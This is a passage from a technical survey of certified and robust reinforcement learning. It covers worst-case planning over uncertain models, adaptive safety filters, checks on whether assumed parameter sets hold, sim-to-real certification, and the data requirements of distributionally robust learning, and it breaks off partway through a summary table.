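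Deciding whether success probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 are possible is PSPACE-complete for an arbitrary number of environments, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. For a fixed number of environments, it takes polynomial time. Chatterjee and colleagues also give an algorithm that approximates the best guaranteed probability in general, but its memory use can grow doubly exponentially. By contrast, no algorithm can solve the corresponding problems for partially observable MDPs (POMDPs), in which the policy never sees the full state.

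Forbidding memory doesn't make planning easy either. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) study how to maximize the worst-case reward over several MDPs in a fixed number of steps. This problem is PSPACE-complete for policies with memory. For policies that see only the current state and the time, they prove that it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem whose complexity class lies between NP and PSPACE.

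These results all concern finding a policy. Checking a finite-memory policy against a short list of models is routine. The analyst adds the memory to the state and evaluates the policy in each model. A continuous range of θ is harder to handle because a rectangular bound lets the opponent change θ after the policy has learned it, so the certificate reflects little or none of the benefit of learning. Cutting the range into small pieces, as with the drone, would let the certificate reflect much of that benefit when there are few parameters.

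### Policies with a few memory states

One way around the hardness is to settle for a good policy with a small memory. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) does this for problems in which the policy has access to neither the model nor its full state. The opponent picks one model at the start and must keep it.

In the paper's small example, a robot crosses a grid with an obstacle in one of three positions. The robot can't observe its own position, only whether there is an obstacle in its current row, and a wind sometimes pushes it south. A policy designed for one obstacle position hits the obstacle at least once on average for at least one of the other two. The paper's policy has two memory states, which it uses to identify the obstacle's position. For the obstacle position where this policy does worst, its expected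 penalty is at most that of a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle once.

The algorithm is a gradient method that uses a verification program to find the worst model for the current policy. The verifier merges the parts that many models share, so it doesn't have to evaluate each model separately. It computes the policy's true worst-case value over the listed models, so the final policy has a certificate, though it isn't guaranteed to be the best policy.

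The largest test had about 131,000 models. The competing methods could train on only ten sampled models, and the best of them reached 64% of the new method's worst-case value. Most of that gap came from the method rather than from seeing more models, because the new method still reached 91% when it trained on the same ten. On a problem with 1,600 models, however, training on ten gave a worst-case value 23% higher than training on all of them, so the search can end far from the optimum. Picking models at random, as in domain randomization, worked nearly as well on a problem with 140 models but much worse on the largest one.

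Bovy and colleagues also cite a 2026 method by Hudák and colleagues that uses deep reinforcement learning to find such policies. For certification, the main limitation is that the list is finite. If the wind can take any value between 0.1 and 0.3, a certificate for the listed values doesn't cover the whole range unless the analyst also bounds what happens between them.

### Safety filters that learn the parameters

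A safety filter checks each action a policy proposes and replaces it if it might be unsafe. If the filter also learns θ, it can become less restrictive during the run.

The one-dimensional system again serves as an example, with θ between 0 and 3, an unknown disturbance of up to 0.1 per step, and a requirement that x stay between −2 and 2. At x = 1, the action u = −1.5 is safe for every θ, because the next state must lie between −1.6 and 1.6. If that state is 1.1, θ must be between 2.5 and 2.7, and u = −2.6x will bring the following state within 0.21 of zero. The filter keeps only the values of θ that fit every observation so far. If θ is fixed and the limit on the disturbance is right, the filter never removes the true value, so every action it approves is safe.

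The guarantee fails if θ later drops to 1.5. The filter would still be using the range 2.5 to 2.7, and its next action would push x past zero. An observation that fits no value in that range would reveal the change, but only after the system had responded to the action. A filter for drifting parameters must therefore widen its range at every step by as much as θ could have moved.

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) developed a filter for robots whose equations of motion are unknown. It re-estimates the dynamics from recent data instead of narrowing a proven range. Neural networks trained in advance supply basic patterns of motion, and the filter finds the weighted sum of these patterns that best fits the latest transitions. Near a hazard, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts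 the next state for each, and subtracts a margin based on recent prediction errors. It then picks at random among the highest-scoring actions that pass. If none passes, it takes the highest-scoring one.

Their theorem bounds the long-run share of steps with a safety violation by

δ + ε̄(1 − δ).

Here δ is the probability that a prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε̄ accounts for steps at which the filter has no safe action to choose. The experiments use δ = 0.02. If ε̄ were 0.05, the bound would be about 0.069, or 69 violations per 1,000 steps. But the theorem establishes only that some ε̄ between 0 and 1 exists, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing ε̄ = 0 would take complete knowledge of the dynamics. The theorem also assumes that the margin is correctly calibrated, which is least likely just after a sudden change, when the recent errors come from the old dynamics.

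The practical results are more encouraging than the bound. In simulated navigation tasks, training covered masses, friction and other parameters between 0.3 and 1.7 times their normal values, while the tests used values as low as 0.15 and as high as 2.5 times normal. The filter, combined with a training penalty for risky actions, balanced reward and safety better than six existing methods, even though those methods received the true parameters. The robots were close enough to a hazard to trigger the full check on 7% to 29% of steps, and computing time rose by 5% to 45%. Kwon and colleagues have not yet tested the filter on a real robot.

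### Caution that fades with experience

A policy can also start out cautious and become less so as it identifies its environment. Han and Feng train a policy in many simulated environments, along with an encoder network that estimates the environment's type from recent transitions. Two other networks learn the full distribution of future rewards and safety costs, not just their averages. At deployment, the system can therefore give bad outcomes more weight while the estimate is poor and less as the estimate improves, without retraining.

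This addresses a weakness of worst-case policies, which remain as cautious on the thousandth step as on the first. Han and Feng also derive an upper bound on the safety cost and prove safety while the risk level changes. The proof is only as reliable as its measure of how well the system has identified the environment. Their encoder multiplies one bell curve per observed transition, and the result gets narrower with every transition, even when the curves' centers differ. A narrow estimate therefore doesn't by itself show that the real environment resembles any of the simulated ones.

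### Exploration is itself dangerous

Defenders of fixed, cautious policies can reply that a system has to stay safe long enough to learn. A wrong first guess loses one reward in the two-model example, but in the filter example it could take the system out of the safe region. If the system starts at x = 1.5 instead of 1, the possible next states span 4.7 units, while the safe region is only 4 units wide. No first action is then safe for every θ, and the filter can't learn anything until it has taken one. A safe first action exists only if the system starts within about 1.27 of zero.

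The drone's problem is worse because a crash is its clearest evidence about the wind. Suppose the wind is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. Surviving the first crossing raises the probability of the lighter wind only from 50% to 56%. An operator would need about 80 attempts at that crossing to tell the two apart with about a 1% chance of error either way, and would lose about 8 drones in the lighter wind or 24 in the stronger one. A wind gauge, or a measurement of how far the drone drifts in open air, would give the same information at almost no risk.

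The case for learning is strong when harmless observations reveal θ much faster than θ changes, and weak when only failures reveal it. Engineers can measure both speeds. For the waste-collecting boat that Batista and colleagues tested, a team could log how quickly thruster strength drifts in normal use and how many seconds of steering are needed to estimate that strength. They could then cut one thruster to half strength at random moments and compare a fixed worst-case policy, a policy with memory and a policy with an adaptive filter. The most informative figures would be the safety violations just after the start and just after each cut, when a learning policy has the least information about θ. If the learning policies are about as safe as the fixed one in those periods and perform better the rest of the time, the objection about exploration is much weaker for that kind of machine.

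## Whether the assumed set or distribution matches the real environment

A certificate guarantees that the policy reaches its certified value if the environment belongs to the assumed set or comes from the assumed distribution. The proof does not establish that the real environment meets this condition, so an engineer has to support it with other evidence.

### How the condition fails

The simplest error is a set that is too small. How much harm this does depends on the system. The drone's short route, certified at 0.63 for winds between 0.1 and 0.3, succeeds with probability 0.60 at θ = 0.4. In stronger winds the second crossing is certain to succeed, so the route's success probability is 1 − θ, or 0.50 at θ = 0.5 and 0.40 at θ = 0.6. A wind slightly stronger than expected therefore makes only a few more flights fail. By contrast, the system x′ = θx + u with u = −1.5x is stable for every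 θ between 0.8 and 1.2, but at θ = 0.5 the state no longer shrinks, and at θ = 0.4 it grows by 10% per step. An engineer can look for such a threshold by widening the set until the certificate fails, and then judge how plausible that value of θ is.

A certificate can also be false because the formula is wrong, even if the range is right. Suppose the wind helps only half as much at the second crossing as the engineers think, so that the crossing succeeds with probability 0.6 + 0.5θ. The short route then succeeds with probability 0.585, 0.56 and 0.525 at winds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. This is below the certified 0.63 in every wind, and the engineers couldn't discover the error by measuring the wind alone, however accurately they did it.

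Some effects have no parameter, such as the one-step delay that destabilized the most robust controller, or the limit on how fast the waste-collecting boat could change its thruster commands. A violation-risk certificate avoids errors from leaving out such effects if the team measures performance in real environments, because the measurements include every effect. But the certificate covers only new environments from the same distribution, so one based on 300 summer days may not apply in winter.

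### When the set is larger than needed

An engineer worried about these errors can widen the set. If the wind range becomes 0 to 0.6, the short route's worst case drops to 0.40 and the planner takes the detour at 0.55. If the wind never leaves the original range, taking the detour loses at least 8 more drones per 100 flights than the short route would.

Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, offer a compromise between the two sets. The analyst specifies a series of nested sets, each with a probability that it contains the parameters. Suppose the wind is between 0.1 and 0.3 on at least 95% of days and between 0 and 0.6 on all of them. The least favorable distribution that fits both statements gives the short route an average success probability of

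0.95 × 0.63 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.6185,

so the planner can keep the short route without ignoring strong winds. The guarantee is now about an average over days, and it needs evidence for the 95%.

### Valid bounds from a set that excludes the true model

When the uncertainty comes from limited data, the analyst can skip the set and ask directly for a performance level that the policy probably reaches. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study this percentile criterion. It chooses the policy π and the level y together:

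maximize y, subject to Pr{J(π, P) ≥ y | data} ≥ 1 − δ.

The formula resembles the violation-risk guarantee, but here the probability describes what the analyst believes about the one real environment after combining a prior with the data. In the violation-risk guarantee, the probability describes how often different environments occur.

Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports an approximation by Delage and Mannor whose error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(δN), where N is the number of samples of the least-sampled state-action pair. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) instead treats robust MDPs with rectangular sets as a tractable approximation. This usually means building a set that contains the true model with probability 1 − δ and certifying the worst case over it.

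Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, show that this asks for more than the proof needs. The lower-bound argument for robust MDPs uses a single inequality in each state,

min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) v(s′) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) v(s′),

where P is the true model and v is the table of values computed for the policy. The set 𝒫(s, a) doesn't have to contain the true distribution. It only has to contain some distribution that is at least as bad for this particular v.

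In one example, ten samples of an action led to three next states 3, 2 and 5 times. Suppose the value function v is 0 in the first two states and 1 in the third, so only the third state's probability matters. With a uniform prior, the posterior for that probability is Beta(6, 7), which has a mean of 0.46 and lies above 0.288 with probability 90%. A set containing only the distribution (0.407, 0.305, 0.288) therefore gives a valid 90% lower bound on the expected value of v, even though the true distribution in the example is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5).

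| Set, at 90% confidence | Certified value of Σ p(s′) v(s′) |
|---|---|
| L1-ball from Weissman's inequality | 0.05 |
| L1-ball around the posterior mean holding 90% of the posterior | About 0.21 |
| The single distribution above | 0.288 |
| True value | 0.5 |

Much of this gain doesn't depend on the prior. If the analyst had fixed v before seeing the data, a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound on the third probability would give 0.267. The Bayesian argument has the advantage of letting v depend on the data, because it treats the data as given and only the model as uncertain.

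The tighter bound holds for one policy, whereas an ordinary confidence region covers all policies at once. It is also circular, since v and the set depend on each other. Petrik and Russell's RSVF algorithm handles this by solving the robust MDP, enlarging the set until it is safe for every table v found so far, and repeating until the set is also safe for the newest table. The loop may never end, in which case the analyst can use ordinary credible sets, which hold a chosen share of the posterior.

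One test used a single transition to five states, at 95% confidence, with 200 simulated data sets of each size. Hoeffding-style sets and credible sets never gave a false bound, which suggests they were too large. RSVF's bounds were false about 5% of the time, as intended. But in two complete MDPs, none of the robust methods gave a false bound, so even RSVF was too cautious there. The prior is another assumption that has to match reality. In the single-transition test, the researchers drew the true model from the same prior that the methods used, so the result doesn't show what happens when the prior is wrong.

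### An empty parameter region as a warning

If several transitions share parameters, the data can contradict the model. Schnitzer and colleagues build a parameter region that is empty with probability at most δ if the formulas are correct, so checking whether it is empty tests the formulas.

To see how the test behaves, suppose the drone with the wrong formula flies in a steady wind of 0.2, so the first crossing succeeds with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.7. The engineers still believe the second probability is 0.6 + θ, so they would infer a wind of 0.2 from the first crossing and 0.1 from the second. The table uses Hoeffding intervals with δ = 0.001 and assumes the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities. The short route's true value is 0.56.

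| Samples of each crossing | Winds that fit both | Certified value using the shared wind | Certified value from separate intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.100 to 0.244 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.136 to 0.164 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 1,700 | None | None | 0.49 |

Between about 415 and 1,660 samples, the shared formula produces a false certificate without warning. The region looks reassuringly small in that range because the two intervals barely overlap. An unusually narrow region with few samples is therefore a reason to check the formulas. Comparing the two certified values doesn't reveal the error, since a correct model would also give a higher value than the separate intervals.

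The test can't detect every wrong formula. For example, if the log covered only the first crossing, some wind would fit any observed frequency. An empty region also doesn't identify which formula is wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues used only correct models in their main experiments, so the results don't show how much data the test needs in larger problems. Someone could find out by corrupting one formula at a time in the Mars rover model and counting the trajectories until the region becomes empty.

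### When the distribution shifts

A violation-risk certificate can survive a limited change in the distribution of environments. Let ℙ be the distribution at certification, ℚ the later one, and B the set of environments where the policy achieves less than c. The total-variation distance TV between ℙ and ℚ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set. B is such a set, so

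ℚ(B) ≤ ℙ(B) + TV ≤ ε + TV.

When the distribution of environments changes, the new risk is at most the old bound plus the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. Suppose 300 sampled environments gave a bound of ε = 0.0152, and storms then rise from 1% of days to 3%, while the mix of weather within stormy days and within calm days stays the same. The distance is 0.02, so the new bound is 0.0352. Nobody can improve this bound without knowing more about which environments the policy does badly in, because all the added probability might fall on them.

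The bound soon becomes weak. If half of all weather conditions become 20% more common and the other half 20% less common, the distance is 0.1 and the new bound is 0.115. A different measure does better here. If no condition becomes more than r times as common, then

ℚ(B) ≤ rε,

which gives 0.018 for r = 1.2. For the storms, where r is 3, it gives 0.046, so adding the distance is better. An analyst who knows both numbers can use the lower bound.

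Neither bound helps if the drone moves somewhere with weather that never occurred before, because the distance can then be as large as 1 and r is infinite. Both numbers are also hard to estimate when θ has many components, because most combinations of values never occur twice in a sample. For a single wind speed, the team can compare histograms. In more complicated cases, it is probably easier to sample new environments and certify the policy again, which takes 300 environments for the same bound however much has changed.

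### Measuring a model's error against a simulator

An effect that no parameter represents can still enter a proof as a disturbance of bounded size. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) estimate the bound from data as a function γ(x, u) of the state and the action. This function is an upper bound on the difference between the next state predicted by a simple mathematical model and the average next state in a detailed, noisy simulator. They assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, so the method doesn't measure the simulator's own error.

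The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a small distance of one of them.
2. From each sample state, run the simulator many times with each of a finite list of actions, and average the results.
3. Fit the smallest function that lies above all the observed differences, plus a margin for sampling error.
4. Add an allowance for the states between the samples, based on a limit on how fast the dynamics can change from one state to the next.

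A controller designed for the simple model with disturbances of up to γ(x, u) should then also work, on average, in the detailed simulator.

The margin comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If the simulated outcomes have a variance of at most M, the average of n runs is off by more than a margin m with probability at most M/(m²n). With M = 0.007, n = 1,000 and m = 0.05, this is 0.0028. (The paper lists this probability next to a margin of 0.01, for which the formula gives 0.07.)

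In the first experiment, a small wheeled robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller from the researchers' earlier method, which ignored the simulator's randomness, collided in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same starting point, and its stated guarantee was 95.95%. In the second experiment, a pendulum had to stay within a safe range. The earlier controller failed in the simulator. With the new controller, the average of 1,000 runs stayed in range, and the stated guarantee was 93.8%.

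The guarantee is weaker than it appears from these percentages. It covers only the average trajectory, which can pass between two obstacles while individual runs hit them. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and action at a time, but the bound must hold in every state the controller visits. The probability that all the bounds hold together can be much lower than the probability that any one of them holds, as with the intervals of an interval MDP.

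The researchers hope to measure the gap on real machines. The main obstacle will be collecting enough data. At the spacing given for the wheeled robot, covering all its positions and headings takes at least 4.9 million sample states, each with 441 actions and 1,000 repetitions. That is far more data than a real robot, or the paper's 8.7 hours of simulation, could supply.

### Certifying from the real machine's data

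A team that already runs a safe policy can avoid the question of how good its simulator is. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) describes Dejavu, a test for whether a candidate policy trained in simulation can replace this baseline policy. The test uses only data from the baseline running in the real environment, so the candidate never acts there before passing.

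The test relies on importance weighting. Suppose the baseline brakes near an obstacle with probability 0.5 and the candidate would do so with probability 0.6. A run in which the baseline braked then counts 1.2 times, and a run in which it didn't counts 0.8 times. Over several steps the factors multiply. If wₜ is the product up to step t and cₜ is the safety cost at that step, the candidate's expected total cost is

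E[w₀c₀ + γw₁c₁ + γ²w₂c₂ + …],

averaged over the baseline's runs. The weights depend only on the two policies, so the formula contains neither the simulator nor the transition probabilities. An unsuspected delay does no harm, because it has already affected the recorded runs.

The program calculates an upper confidence bound on this average with the same kind of betting argument that Kueffner and colleagues use, so it can check the bound after every batch of runs. The candidate replaces the baseline if the bound, plus a small allowance for costs after the recording ends, is within the cost limit.

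A company may keep testing candidate policies for years, and a fixed error probability per test would eventually add up to more than 1. Dejavu instead divides a total allowed error probability among the tests in shares of ½, ⅙, 1/12 and so on, which sum to 1. When a candidate passes, Dejavu reuses that test's share in later tests. In the experiments, the total was 0.075, plus 0.025 for the first baseline, so the probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was at most 10%.

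The proof assumes that:

- the cost per step has a known maximum;
- the product of the weights never exceeds a chosen limit;
- nobody trains or chooses a candidate using the current baseline's real-world data;
- the first baseline is safe, or has passed a similar test;
- the recorded runs are independent and the real dynamics don't change.

A poor simulator doesn't invalidate the test, but it increases the amount of data needed. It tends to produce candidates that are unsafe in reality, which the test should reject, or only just safe, which take a lot of data to approve. The number of runs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/s, where s is the gap between the cost limit and the candidate's cost, and in proportion to 1/s² when the weighted costs vary a lot.

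Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three benchmarks with 20 training runs each. The "real" environments were also simulations, deliberately made harder than the training simulations. The program capped the product of the weights at about 2.72. If the assumption about the weights held, the average weight after capping would be exactly 1.

| Benchmark | What differs from the training simulator | Cost limit | Average weight after cutting | Cost that the cut could hide |
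|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot with a speed limit | Stronger motors, less mass and damping | 5 | 0.80 | 20 |
| Navigation around hazards | Similar changes, plus a one-step delay | 8 | 0.92 | 8 |
| Icy grid | Moves succeed 30–40% of the time, not 50% | 1.4 | 0.98 | 1.3 |

Dejavu met its safety target on all three and collected more reward than the other safe methods, including SPiDR, whose penalty the researchers had to tune separately for each environment. An older test of the same kind was safe but rarely improved on its starting policy. A method that learned directly in the "real" environment collected the most reward but often exceeded the cost limit.

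The average weights show, however, that the assumption failed on every benchmark. Cutting a weight can only lower the estimated cost, so a policy can look safer than it is. The last column uses the paper's own bound on this error and assumes that the loss of weight is the same at every step. The figure is pessimistic because it also assumes that all the lost weight belonged to steps with the maximum cost. Still, for the running robot it is four times the cost limit, so the theorem doesn't certify the policies in that experiment. The evidence that they were safe comes from separate evaluation runs, which a real operator wouldn't have before deployment. A stricter version could add the estimated error to the bound, but then few candidates would pass.

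The other limitation, which Tangri and Calliess acknowledge, is that Dejavu needs a lot of data. With the settings for the running robot, even a candidate with no recorded cost would need at least 427 runs of 1,000 steps to pass the first test. Dejavu used an average of 9.57 million "real" steps on that benchmark. Dejavu also needs a baseline that acts somewhat randomly, because a baseline that never tries an action provides no data about it. The test suits a fleet of delivery robots or a recommendation system better than a new aircraft.

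### What field evidence would show

Most of the evidence that certificates hold at their stated rates comes from simulation, including the tests by Petrik and Russell, Schnitzer and colleagues, and Tangri and Calliess. To test this in the field, researchers would have to finalize the certificates in advance and then count failures in real environments that were not chosen for being easy.

Measuring the violation rate directly takes many flights. Estimating one environment's success probability to within 5 percentage points takes about 380, and the weather may change before the drone has completed them. A test with only one flight per environment can still provide evidence against a certificate. If the success probability is at least c in a share 1 − ε of environments, the average over all environments is at least c(1 − ε). For the drone benchmark with c = 0.71 and ε = 0.027, this bound is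 0.691. If a team flew once in each of 1,000 randomly chosen real conditions, fewer than about 655 arrivals would be strong evidence against the certificate. A higher number wouldn't prove the certificate correct, because very good results in some conditions can offset bad ones in others.

The confidence level has to be checked separately, across many certificates, because a single false one may be due to chance. If 100 independent certificates each have a confidence level of 95%, ten or more would be false only about 3% of the time. A single team is unlikely to issue that many, so companies or regulators would have to pool their records.

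The records should include the measured parameters and the date of each flight. If most failures occur at values of θ outside the assumed set, the set was too small. Failures inside the set suggest a wrong formula or a missing effect. If failures become more common with time since certification, the distribution has probably shifted, and new samples would help the team more than a better proof.

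## What a guarantee costs in performance and computation

Widening the uncertainty set makes a certificate more likely to cover the real environment, but the policy may then perform worse in ordinary conditions. Several benchmarks measure this loss, but they compare methods without certificates, so their scores reflect the effect of robust training and exclude any added burden from the proof itself.

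### Scores on simulated robots

In *RRLS* (Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite), Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) compared five training methods on robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The ordinary method, TD3, trained each robot with fixed masses and friction. Domain randomization drew three of these parameters at random from wide ranges. M2TD3, a max-min version of TD3, trained an opponent alongside the policy to pick values from those ranges that lower the return. After five million training steps, the researchers ran each policy on a grid of parameter values and recorded its average and lowest scores. The table gives means over ten training runs.

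| Robot | Average: TD3 | Average: domain randomization | Average: M2TD3 | Worst: TD3 | Worst: domain randomization | Worst: M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 2,600 | 7,501 | 5,577 | −124 | 20 | 2,323 |
| HalfCheetah (runner) | 2,351 | 6,170 | 4,001 | −546 | 2,211 | 2,032 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 733 | 1,688 | 1,193 | 69 | 245 | 274 |
| Humanoid standing up | 100,533 | 110,940 | 109,598 | 64,577 | 64,887 | 71,901 |
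| Walker (two legs) | 2,965 | 4,611 | 4,311 | 114 | 1,318 | 2,214 |

M2TD3's average score was 1% to 35% below domain randomization's, and its worst score was higher on four of the five robots. The tradeoff was good on Walker, where M2TD3's average was 7% lower but its worst score was 68% higher. On HalfCheetah, its average was 35% lower and its worst score was no better. These figures are rough because repeated training runs differed a lot. For example, M2TD3's worst score on Walker had a standard deviation of 1,330.

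Both methods also beat TD3 on average, so robustness appears not to reduce performance. This is partly because a policy trained only at the reference values was bound to do poorly over the tested ranges. Ant's front left leg could weigh up to 75 times its reference value, and Hopper's reference torso mass of 3.53 lies outside the tested range of 0.1 to 3.0.

Of the remaining two methods, RARL uses an opponent that pushes the robot, and NR-MDP uses one that interferes with the robot's actions. RARL's worst scores were better than TD3's on every robot, but its averages were lower on three of the five. NR-MDP's worst scores were below TD3's on all five, so training against the wrong kind of opponent can reduce performance without making the policy robust to changed parameters.

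Measuring how much robustness lowers performance in an unchanged environment requires scores at the reference parameter values. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports these scores after 1.5 million training steps. Its method, AD-RRL, builds on PolyGRAD, which trains a policy on trajectories from a generative model, and steers the generator toward trajectories with low reward. The researchers also used PPO, another ordinary learning algorithm, both alone and with domain randomization.

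| Robot | PPO | PPO with domain randomization | M2TD3 | PolyGRAD | AD-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,999 | 2,316 | 362 | 3,347 | 3,280 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,408 | 2,429 | 3,117 | 3,879 | 4,126 |
| Walker | 1,894 | 2,385 | 2,948 | 3,489 | 4,358 |

The comparison between PolyGRAD and AD-RRL is the cleanest, because they differ mainly in AD-RRL's pessimism. That pessimism lowered performance by 2% on Hopper and not at all on the other robots. Some of M2TD3's collapse on Hopper may be due to unfinished training rather than caution. It had less than a third of the training steps it had in the suite, where robust methods learned more slowly at first.

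### Wider ranges don't reliably help

In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the training range. They trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, either at the reference values or with one of four levels of domain randomization. The table shows multiples of the reference value for three of the five parameters.

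| Parameter | Narrow | Moderate | Broad | Extensive | Shifted test environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.8 | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 |
| Friction | 0.7–1.3 | 0.6–1.4 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.3–2.0 | 0.5–0.7 or 1.3–1.5 |
| Motor strength | 0.85–1.15 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.6 | 0.7–0.85 or 1.15–1.3 |

Near the reference values, narrow randomization often performed better than no randomization, but widening the range further could undo the gain. In the shifted environments, the broad and extensive ranges did not consistently beat the narrower ones, even though only they include all the test conditions. On the finger-spin task, policies trained on the narrow range did well in environments entirely outside it. Hamed and colleagues' explanation is that a wider range makes the learning problem harder and leaves less experience of each condition. They tested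 only the best training run for each setting, so a team that trains once may get worse results.

Disturbances can also help training. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which users can disturb a robot's observations, actions or surroundings. PCRPO, a method for learning under safety limits, did better on the Walker robot with disturbances than without them. OMPO, a method meant for changing dynamics, still lost much of its performance when gravity and wind varied.

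The worst scores in these studies are the lowest that somebody measured, and the true worst case may be lower still.

### How much data robust learning needs

Distributionally robust reinforcement learning usually uses an uncertainty set with a fixed radius ρ around the training environment. The radius describes how far the real environment may differ, so unlike the confidence intervals described earlier, it does not shrink as data accumulates. The learner still has to estimate the training environment from samples, and researchers have recently studied how many samples it needs to find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best possible.

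For ordinary learning with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the answer is about

SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²),

leaving out constants and logarithms, as in all the bounds below. For robust learning, it depends on how the analyst measures distance. Total variation is half the L1 distance, so the opponent may move up to ρ of probability. In the earlier three-state example, ρ = 0.1 lowers the expected value from 0.80 to 0.70. The χ² divergence instead requires

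Σ (p(s′) − p̂(s′))² / p̂(s′) ≤ ρ.

With ρ = 0.1, the worst distribution assigns probability 0.52 to clear air, 0.30 to being off course and 0.18 to a crash, and the expected value is again 0.70. The two sets give the same worst-case value here but can need very different amounts of data.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that total variation never needs more samples than ordinary learning. The bound is

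SA / ((1 − γ)² max(1 − γ, ρ) ε²),

which is a tenth of the ordinary one for γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.1. To see why, let D be the gap between the highest and lowest robust values of any two states. The opponent can always send a share ρ of the probability to the worst state, so

D ≤ 1 + γ(1 − ρ)D, and therefore D ≤ 1 / (1 − γ(1 − ρ)).

With γ = 0.99, this limit is 100 for ρ = 0 and about 9 for ρ = 0.1. Errors in the transition probabilities do less harm when all states have similar values. But this benefit comes from a more short-sighted goal, since the robust planner behaves roughly as if it looked 9 steps ahead instead of 100.

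With the χ² divergence and ρ around 1, robust learning needs about 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary learning, or 100 times as many for γ = 0.99. Rare transitions are the main difficulty. The opponent can raise a probability p to p + √(ρp(1 − p)), so with ρ = 1 a crash probability of 0.0001 becomes 0.0101, and one of 0.0002 becomes 0.0143. So an error of 0.0001 in estimating p changes the worst-case probability by about 0.0042, which is 42 times the error. Under total variation, the same error changes the worst case by 0.0001.

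A third choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(s′) ln(p(s′)/p̂(s′)). Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, found three regimes:

- For very small ρ, robust learning needs as many samples as ordinary learning.
- For moderate ρ, it needs more, by a factor of at least ρe^ρ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, that is about 80.
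- Once ρ reaches ln(1/p₀), where p₀ is the smallest nonzero transition probability, about SA/p₀ samples are enough for any accuracy.

A small data requirement, as in the last result, doesn't show that the guarantee is useful. At that radius the opponent can put all the probability on the worst possible next state, so the learner only has to find out which transitions can happen at all. For the drone's short route, a crash is always possible, so the certified value would be zero.

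In the moderate range, the upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ) or (1 − γ)/p₀, whichever is larger. Computing the worst case is easy for all three distances. For Kullback–Leibler sets it equals the largest value, over λ ≥ 0, of

−λ ln E[exp(−v/λ)] − λρ,

where the expectation is over the estimated next states. The computer therefore searches over one number instead of over all distributions.

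Fewer results exist for tasks without discounting. Chen, Wang and Si (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first finite-sample guarantee for long-run average reward. It requires a small enough uncertainty radius and about SAt²/ε² samples, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, ε is the allowed error, and t measures how long the starting state affects the system.

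### Learning only from what the training environment shows

These bounds assume a simulator that can start from any state. A learner that can only run episodes in the training environment may rarely reach the states that matter in the worst case.

Suppose a system has to take 30 steps to reach the end of a chain. At each step it advances with probability ½ and otherwise moves to a safe state, where it earns 1 per step from then on. At the end of the chain, one of two actions earns 0.5 and the other earns nothing. With a χ² radius of 1, the opponent can raise each ½ to 1, so in the worst case the system always reaches the end and its reward depends entirely on that last action. In training, where the probability stays at ½, the system reaches the end about once in a billion episodes.

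*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much more often a state can occur in deployment than in training. It proves that learning can become exponentially hard if this ratio is unbounded, and gives an efficient algorithm for when the ratio is bounded. Earlier work on total variation sets avoided this difficulty by assuming a failure state, such as a drone crash, that earns no reward and that the system can't leave. The worst case is then always a shift toward that state, where no action matters.

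*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) states a bound for χ² sets that needs no such conditions and grows only with the fifth power of the episode length H. The number of episodes the chain requires doubles with each added step, which contradicts this bound, so the bound must need some further assumption. The paper's bound for Kullback–Leibler sets contains the factor exp(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ for ten steps.

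### The largest systems with certificates

The next table collects the largest examples from the experiments in earlier sections. The computers differed, so only large differences in time mean much.

| Guarantee | Example | Uncertainty covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over transition probabilities | Schnitzer and colleagues' Mars rover, 1.75 million states | 1,543 probability formulas | 38 minutes |
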